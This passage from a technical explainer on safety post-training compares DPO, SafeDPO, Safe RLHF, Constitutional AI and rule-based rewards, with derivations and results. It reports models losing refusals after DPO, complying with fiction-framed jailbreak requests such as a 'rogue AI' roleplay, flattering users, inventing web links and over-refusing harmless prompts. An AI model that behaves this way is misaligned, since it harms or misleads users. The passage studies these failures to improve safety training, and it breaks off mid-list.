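$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In the earlier two-reply example, where the reference model wrote the demonstration 5% of the time, $\pi^*$ writes it 95.5% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 8.8% with $\beta$ at 1.

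The formula is no use for training as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. With the model in training in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, the difference between the two rewards becomes the margin, $m$:

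$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin compares how strongly the model favours the preferred response with how strongly the reference model does. Fitting it to the annotators' choices gives the DPO loss, which is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma(m)$$

Before training, the model equals the reference model, so $m$ is zero and every pair adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the loss. If the preferred response becomes three times as probable and the other response a third as probable, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin rises to 0.22 and the loss falls to 0.59. The gradient for one pair is

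$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ on each pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. At the margin of 1.03 that Menezes and colleagues reached with Manacá, the weight was still 0.26, about half its initial value.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model to describe the annotators' choices correctly. Most data sets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks like one on which all annotators would agree. If one response always beats the other in the data, the loss keeps falling as the margin between them grows without limit, and $\beta$ stops holding the model near the reference. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, addresses this by giving the margin a fixed target size.

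The reference model also has to give some probability to every reply that the best policy would use. Language models technically do this, since no token's probability is exactly zero. But DPO can still fail in practice if a reply's starting probability is very low, as probably happened with Manacá's refusals.

Finally, the pairs have to cover enough of the replies the model might give. The loss has no term for replies outside the data set, whereas a scorer in online RLHF can give a low score to anything the model produces. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, add that some of the theoretical guarantees assume the responses came from the reference model itself. Developers who use other models' responses often run SFT on the preferred ones first, to bring the reference model closer to the data, but Cherednichenko and Klypa find this unconvincing. They also point out that developers rarely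 train until the loss reaches its minimum. The derivation describes the model at that minimum, so the model a developer actually gets depends on how training proceeded.

These objections weaken the claim that DPO does the same thing as online RLHF with fewer resources. They don't show that DPO works badly, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### Learning from two weak answers

If nobody can supply a reference response, the most attractive property of DPO is that the preferred response doesn't have to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how far this goes. They took a public preference data set, UltraFeedback, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either with SFT on the preferred responses or with DPO on the pairs. The scores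 are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills:

| Model | Before training | After SFT on the preferred responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both Llama models got worse when trained to imitate the weaker models. They improved slightly when trained on the difference between a weak response and a weaker one, which Geng and colleagues call the delta.

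A simpler experiment shows that DPO can push a model in the direction of the preferred answer, far past both answers in the pair. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

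Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct classifier and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ two imperfect teachers of length 1, with $\theta_c$ the more accurate. Preferring $\theta_c$'s labels to $\theta_r$'s moves the student, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$. That direction has a positive component along $\theta^*$ no matter how weak both teachers are, because $\theta_c$ is closer to $\theta^*$ than $\theta_r$ is. The teachers' errors also move the student perpendicular to $\theta^*$, but in high dimensions those errors are nearly unrelated to the student's own. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten such teacher pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

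The result also holds at the scale of a full training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on pairs that GPT-4o had chosen from the output of much larger models. The GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with responses from two small Qwen models and always marked the larger model's response as preferred, without judging individual pairs. When they later labelled the pairs with GPT-4o, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time.

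None of this is a safety result. The benchmarks measure capability, and when Geng and colleagues ran six safety benchmarks on the same models, the scores went down:

| DPO data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Capability (11 benchmarks) | Safety (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 87.3 |
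| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 85.5 |

Each gain in capability came with a loss of safety. With the best Qwen data, the model refused plainly worded harmful requests as often as before, but its average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which were the same in all these data sets, contained little that could teach safety. They offer another explanation for the worst result. The preferred responses came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the rejected ones, so the preferred responses were worse in this respect.

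That explanation fits the experiment with bold headings. DPO moves the model along whatever differences the pairs contain, whether or not the developer intended them. For the painkiller question, a developer could pair a cold refusal with a slightly less cold one and might get a model that is warmer than either. Judging by the 81 headings, the model could also become too warm to be useful. A weak preferred response is acceptable only if it is better than the rejected one in the respect that matters.

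### SafeDPO

Developers can make safety an explicit part of preference training by labelling it. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which annotators have chosen the more helpful of two responses and marked each as safe or unsafe. The method is designed to maximise the usual objective while requiring that the model never give an unsafe response.

They get there by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. In the formula for $\pi^*$, $e^{r/\beta}$ then becomes zero, so the best policy never writes that response. The true rewards of the safe responses are still unknown, but any safe response now beats any unsafe one. Kim and colleagues show that a developer can therefore get the same result by rearranging the data and running ordinary DPO:

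| More helpful response | Other response | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps it |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the labels |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards it |

In the painkiller pair, SafeDPO would train the model to prefer response A even if the annotator had chosen B as more helpful. If both responses were safe, it would train the model to prefer the one the annotator found more helpful.

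Kim and colleagues then add a safety margin, $\Delta$. With $h = 1$ for an unsafe response and $h = 0$ for a safe one, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \Delta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)$$

The extra term affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. With $\Delta$ at 2, the weight on such a pair starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5, and it doesn't fall to 0.5 until the margin reaches 2. The term doesn't change the best policy, which already requires an infinite gap between safe and unsafe responses. In practice, though, a very large $\Delta$ of 50 made the model less helpful.

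Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with several methods using about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set. The main comparison was with Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models and then runs PPO. Five annotators rated responses to 100 test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497, and the SFT model from which both started scored 0.43 and 0.868. The two methods therefore performed about equally, and both were much less helpful than the SFT model on a test set with many harmful questions.

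They were not equal on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness choices | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response was unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness choices | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
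| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO stopped every unsafe response but refused almost four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hard constraint, under which no amount of helpfulness can justify even a small risk. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the product. The second row of the table may be more useful to developers, because it shows that removing pairs whose preferred response was unsafe achieved very little. The training data also needed pairs in which a safe response was preferred to an unsafe one.

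The method depends on someone who can label a response as safe or unsafe. For the painkiller question, the label would rule out response B, but a cold refusal and a reply that asks whether the user is all right would get the same label. Only the helpfulness choices would separate those two.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

The main objection to DPO is that its loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less probable, because the loss depends on their relative probability. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and that of the other from 0.10 to 0.001. The preferred response was twice as probable as the other and is now 50 times as probable, so the loss has improved. But about a quarter of the total probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

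Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to replies that mean much the same as the preferred one. To see where it goes, they trained three small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but it mostly moved to variants such as lower-case "yes".

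The cause lies in how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the product of the two lists (multiply them position by position and add up). DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the other word's list. Here is an invented case with two numbers per word, one for negative meaning and one for how short and common the word is:

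| Word | List | Change in score for one step along "No" minus "Never", (−0.2, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1.0, 0.5) | +0.30 |
| Never | (1.2, −0.5) | −0.74 |
| Yes | (−1.0, 0.8) | +1.00 |

"No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the negative meaning. The remaining difference is that "No" is shorter and more common than "Never", which is equally true of "Yes". Minimising the loss widens the gap between "No" and "Never" at each step, but "Yes" gains fastest and eventually takes most of the probability.

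For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure that they call the CHES score. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden states that the model produces while reading response $y$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \|H(y_w)\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. In experiments that trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores always led to more displacement. The number of characters that differed between the responses did not predict displacement.

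Next they tested the effect on safety. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked refusals as better than other responses, and a reward model broke ties. They then ran DPO solely to increase refusals, with no helpful examples in the data. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts held out of training.

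For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes what the two responses share, which is mainly the refusal. Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained separately on pairs in which neither response was a refusal.

This is serious evidence against using DPO carelessly for safety. The set-up is realistic, since a developer who improves a fairly safe model by sampling and ranking its own responses will get many pairs of refusals. But DPO doesn't always fail this way. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and found that DPO and SafeDPO gave some of the lowest rates of harmful responses, even though both showed strong displacement in the model they examined for it. Both methods did lead to more over-refusal and worse answers. Geng and colleagues also saw both responses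 in a pair lose probability, in the only two of their 21 Qwen data sets that made the model worse. In those two, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32-billion or 14-billion one, and all of them were much better than the model in training could write.

Displacement also weakens the argument that preference pairs are most useful where a good and a poor answer differ by one sentence, because those pairs are also the most likely to have high CHES scores. A developer can train a model on the difference between two mediocre answers, but only if the difference is large enough for the model to represent.

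### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies in the refusal experiment:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This reversed the fall in refusals, and so did keeping up to 15%. With more than that, refusal rates dropped again.
- They added an SFT term to the loss. This also prevented the fall but raised refusals by less than filtering did.
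- They used responses from a range of other models, which people had labelled. The preferred responses then gained probability, and refusals didn't fall.

Filtering takes little compute, since the model only has to read each pair once, but it discards at least 85% of the labels the developer paid for. It would be better to avoid making pairs that would be filtered out, for example by sampling until one response refuses and one doesn't.

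Two methods from 2026 change the loss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, were concerned with overfitting. For each response they estimate mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which measures how much seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the response. They split a safety data set in half and found that pairs with similar values for the two responses produced a safer model, although the other half produced larger margins in training. Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the preferred response's term in the loss by

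$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and gives the other response more weight when the preferred one gets less. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, they report an 8.01% improvement over baseline methods on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark.

B-DPO might not help with displacement, and could make it worse. Zhao and colleagues found that on unsafe prompts the preferred response tends to have higher mutual information than the rejected one, so it gets a lower weight. If the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor, the B-DPO loss decreases, whereas the ordinary DPO loss would stay the same.

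Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, deals with displacement directly. It removes the reference model from the comparison between the two responses and uses it in a separate penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

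The penalty is zero when a response has the same probability as under the reference model, and it grows as that probability moves in either direction. If the preferred response becomes 100 times less probable, the penalty for that response is 1.6 times $\beta$. Lowering the probability of both responses together is therefore penalised, unlike in DPO. The constant $\tau$ weakens the update from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, Suan came close to DPO on harmful requests, with less over-refusal and better answers. They chose Suan's settings from their own experiments but ran the other methods with published defaults, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. However, when they varied $\beta$ for all three methods on Llama 3.1, Suan still did better than DPO and SafeDPO on over-refusal and helpfulness.

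### Tracing lost safeguards to single pairs

A model can also refuse less after DPO because the preference pairs taught it to comply. The best-documented case involves Olmo, a model family whose training data and intermediate versions Ai2 publishes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) compares OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. The SFT version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, the model still refused the bare request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

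To find the cause, Goodfire used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. For each one, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the results into a single direction.
2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one.
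3. They ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the direction of the harmful behaviour.
4. They changed the pairs at the top of the ranking and ran DPO again from the SFT model.

In the top pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive request and the rejected response refused. The requests were mostly for crude or sexual fiction and mockery of real people, not for weapons or poisons. Goodfire tested three changes on 120 new prompts:

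| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics, instruction following or over-refusal |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Delete all responses from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

Swapping the two responses in bad pairs worked better here than deleting the pairs, as SafeDPO beat the version of DPO that only dropped bad pairs. Ranking the pairs to find the bad ones cost about $30 in computing, while an AI judge that read every pair cost about $500 and was less accurate. But the ranking started from a known fault, so a developer who hadn't noticed the problem with word limits couldn't have built it.

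Goodfire suggests that many of the top pairs are mislabelled, though this is debatable for some of them. In one, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected response was a refusal. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the preferred response was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The data set therefore rewarded both writing mockery and refusing to write it, possibly because different models and raters had different standards for what to refuse. Mistaken and inconsistent labels are a problem for every method that learns from preferences.

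In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) later searched for problems in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, without knowing in advance what they were. Ai2 built this set of about 260,000 pairs by combining pairs made by delta learning, pairs chosen by a GPT judge, and multi-turn conversations (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The researchers ran the responses through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They checked which groups of features were more common in preferred responses. Before any DPO, this predicted most of the change that training would cause in the model's answers, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect prediction). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 0.58.

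One group of preference pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user describes an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer, and the preferred response plays along. In tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO increased compliance with harmful requests in every model family. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which most users would welcome. Ai2 (2026) accepts the finding and says that such pairs explain part of the lost safety.

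Bhalla and colleagues tried three fixes. They filtered the data, steered the model's activations during training, and changed the reward. In the last of these, called reward shaping, the developer measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept, $s(x,y)$, and subtracts it from the reward that is implicit in DPO:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It also preserved much of the gain in general ability from DPO. Filtering can only stop the model from learning bad preferences, whereas with a larger $\lambda$ the model can learn better preferences than the data contain.

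Other faults were harder to remove. DPO on Dolci made the model flatter users who sent nonsensical physics theories, and made it invent web links when users asked for help with sensitive topics. The fixes reduced both on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. In an answer to the painkiller question, an invented link to a crisis service could do real harm. Bhalla and colleagues think the flattery is hard to isolate because the model was already prone to it after SFT and the pairs contained too few examples of it.

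A reward model trained on Dolci would probably have learned to favour the same compliant answers, so these findings alone don't favour online RLHF. They do point to an advantage of DPO's fixed data set, which is that every comparison that will shape the model exists before training starts. The developer can search the comparisons, correct them and repeat the run to see what changed. In online RLHF, the developer can inspect the scorer before training, but the answers it will score don't exist yet.

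## The case for online reinforcement learning

With online RLHF, the developer only needs a way to score what the model writes, so nobody has to write an answer to the painkiller question or supply a pair of answers for it. Training can also produce better answers than any the developer had at the start, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

Online RLHF requires a more complicated training run than SFT or DPO, and the outcome depends heavily on the scorer. Researchers have therefore focused much of their work on the scorer, especially on using written rules instead of human labels to build it.

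### One training step

Suppose the developer uses GRPO and scores replies with the safe-completion rule, which multiplies safety by helpfulness. One step on the painkiller question might go like this:

1. The current model writes four replies. One is warm and useful, two are bare refusals, and one states a dangerous amount.
2. The scorer gives them 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.
3. The algorithm computes each reply's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected. GRPO uses the group's average, 0.375, as the expected score and divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, 0.33. The useful reply gets an advantage of 1.61, each refusal −0.23 and the dangerous reply −1.15.
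4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the useful reply and lowers the probability of those in the others, with larger changes for larger advantages.

A real step covers many prompts at once, and the next step samples new replies from the updated model.

The refusals are safe, but they lose probability here because the model also wrote a better reply. If three of the four replies had stated a dangerous amount, as might have happened earlier in training, the same refusal would have had an advantage of 1.73 and gained probability. A fixed preference pair, by contrast, always pushes the model in the same direction. But if all four replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

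Two limits keep the model from moving too far. One is a clip on each update. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply, and $A_t$ its advantage. The algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) sets the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ at 0.1, so raising the probability of a token in a good reply by more than 10% does not increase the objective further. It also applies a KL penalty at each token to limit how far the model moves from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 for a token that has become twice as probable as under the reference model. The reward model's score is added only at the last token.

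PPO takes the expected score from its value function, while GRPO uses a group average. The value function makes a prediction at every token, so it can trace a low score to the point where a reply starts to state a quantity, but its errors affect every update. GRPO saves the memory a value function would use but needs more sampling. It also gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so a bad sentence in a good reply gains probability along with the rest. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *RSafe* (2025), which describes training safety classifiers by reinforcement learning, treats it as optional.

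### Answers that nobody wrote

The strongest argument for online RLHF is that a model can improve by finding its own rare good answers. Nobody has to know in advance what those answers look like, as long as the scorer can recognise them. Suppose the model writes a good reply to the painkiller question 5% of the time. A sample of eight then contains at least one good reply 34% of the time, and each one the scorer rewards makes good replies more likely in later samples. As good replies become common, the average score rises, and only replies above the new average get a positive advantage.

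Online RLHF only works if the model already writes good replies sometimes. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of eight replies includes a good one less than 0.1% of the time. Developers therefore usually run SFT first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say the main purpose of their SFT stage was to shift the model's replies so that reinforcement learning needed less exploration. Online RLHF therefore reduces the number of demonstrations a developer needs, but rarely to zero.

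Meta's experience with Llama 2 shows that a small number of safety demonstrations might be enough before RLHF (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour, then wrote a safe and helpful response to each. Meta switched entirely to RLHF after "only a few thousand" of these safety demonstrations. It collected 27,540 demonstrations in all, most of them not about safety. The model had quickly learned to address safety concerns and explain why a topic was sensitive. Its safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so more demonstrations from the same annotators might have made it worse. Touvron and colleagues also thought that RLHF might make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

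Annotators then compared responses instead. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration, and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, so neither could have served as a demonstration. Every week, Meta collected new comparisons of responses from its latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the responses it scores change.

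Much of Meta's RLHF used rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The developer samples several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and runs SFT on it. Meta used only this method until the fourth version of the model, then added PPO. So a developer can get part of the benefit of online training with the SFT loss, provided that the targets are the model's own answers, selected by a reward model.

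The Llama 2 account explains Meta's decision to move away from demonstrations but doesn't measure the gain, because Meta didn't report a comparison model that had continued with them. The switch also took 1.4 million human comparisons, so a developer who wants to make the same move because demonstrations are expensive would need a cheaper source of scores.

### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

A single preference label forces the annotator to weigh safety against helpfulness, as with the painkiller pair. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. They first marked each response safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7%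 when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness data. With $y_h$ as the more harmful response in a pair and $y_s$ as the less harmful one, the cost model minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(y_s)\big)\big]$$

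where $s$ is 1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. An ordinary reward model has an arbitrary zero point, but here zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the developer can set a limit.

Training then maximises the average reward $J_R$ while trying to keep

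$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \;\le\; 0$$

where a larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad \ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the model's average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. In the third round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $d$ was 3, which put the limit at −3. Suppose the average cost is −1. This is on the safe side of zero but still above the limit, so $J_C = -1 + 3 = 2$. The update gives $\ln\lambda = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08$, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.083. The loss gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the split moves from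 50–50 to 48–52. If the average cost stays at −1, $\lambda$ passes 2 after seven updates, because each increase makes the next one larger. If the average cost had been −5 instead, $J_C$ would have been −2 and $\lambda$ would have fallen to 0.923, giving helpfulness more weight.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' test set fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the one it started from. Safe RLHF uses a multiplier that changed during training, which they compared with seven fixed weights on the harmfulness penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF. The multiplier was not the only reason for the fall to 2.5%, because each round also added newly labelled data, and from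 the second round the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, a model can meet it and still give some harmful replies. If 95% of replies have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which meets the limit of −3 even though one reply in 20 is clearly harmful. Dai and colleagues chose an average because guaranteeing the safety of every possible reply is hard for reinforcement learning. In theory, SafeDPO's hard constraint closes this gap, but it also led to more over-refusal.

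### Constitutional AI

Labelling for Safe RLHF took about two weeks per round, plus a week of quality checks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives two reasons for relying less on people to compare answers: they may have to read disturbing outputs, and the process doesn't scale efficiently. If the developer can write down what makes an answer better, a model can compare the answers instead.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. In the SFT stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it to produce the training data. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model, given both answers and a principle, assigned each a probability of being the less harmful. This produced 182,831 comparisons without any human label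 for harm. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran RLHF as usual.

Crowdworkers judged the final models significantly less harmful than both the SFT versions and models trained by ordinary RLHF. The final models were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions. This is partly because the annotators' instructions changed. Annotators for the earlier assistant picked the less harmful response, which rewarded evasion, while those who judged the final models were told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones.

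Models trained for too long became harsh about harmful prompts or added the same reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Someone in danger who asked the painkiller question would get a stock phrase. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 principles across the data. They also trained on the labelling model's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices. When that model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

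### Rule-based rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful response" leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's policies into small yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

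$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for a statement, and $w_i$ is its weight. For the painkiller question, a developer might give "acknowledges the user's distress" a weight of 1 and "states a harmful quantity" a weight of −3. If the grader's probabilities for response B were 0.05 and 0.98, the rules would take 2.89 off its score.

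To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, one reply was an ideal refusal, two were flawed refusals and one provided the harmful content. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked these replies correctly, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. The only human labels were those researchers gave to 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions. They also used the ideal replies as SFT data.

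Members of the team then compared three models without knowing which was which:

| Safety signal | Replies free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model has the best combined score (F1), but the human-data model was safer. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in 4% of the rule-based model's replies and 0.2% of the human-data model's. The model with no safety data also has a higher F1 score than the one with human safety data, a ranking few developers would accept for a public chatbot. So the main benefits of the rules were less labeling and less over-refusal, with some loss of safety.

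Human labels also caused problems. After the first run on human data, the model refused every harmless request in the test set because the comparisons contained too few low-rated refusals, and Mu and colleagues had to repair the data. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. A developer using rules could fix this by changing a statement and refitting the weights.

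The rules need a capable grader. The smallest model tested judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%, and models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes rule-based rewards as a good fit for clear rules but harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, where human feedback can help. The painkiller question needs both rules and human feedback, because a rule can catch a harmful quantity, but whether a question about suicide sounds caring or intrusive is a more subjective judgment.

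### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, the rules only produce scores, and the model in training has to work out from those scores what the rules are. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the rules themselves. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
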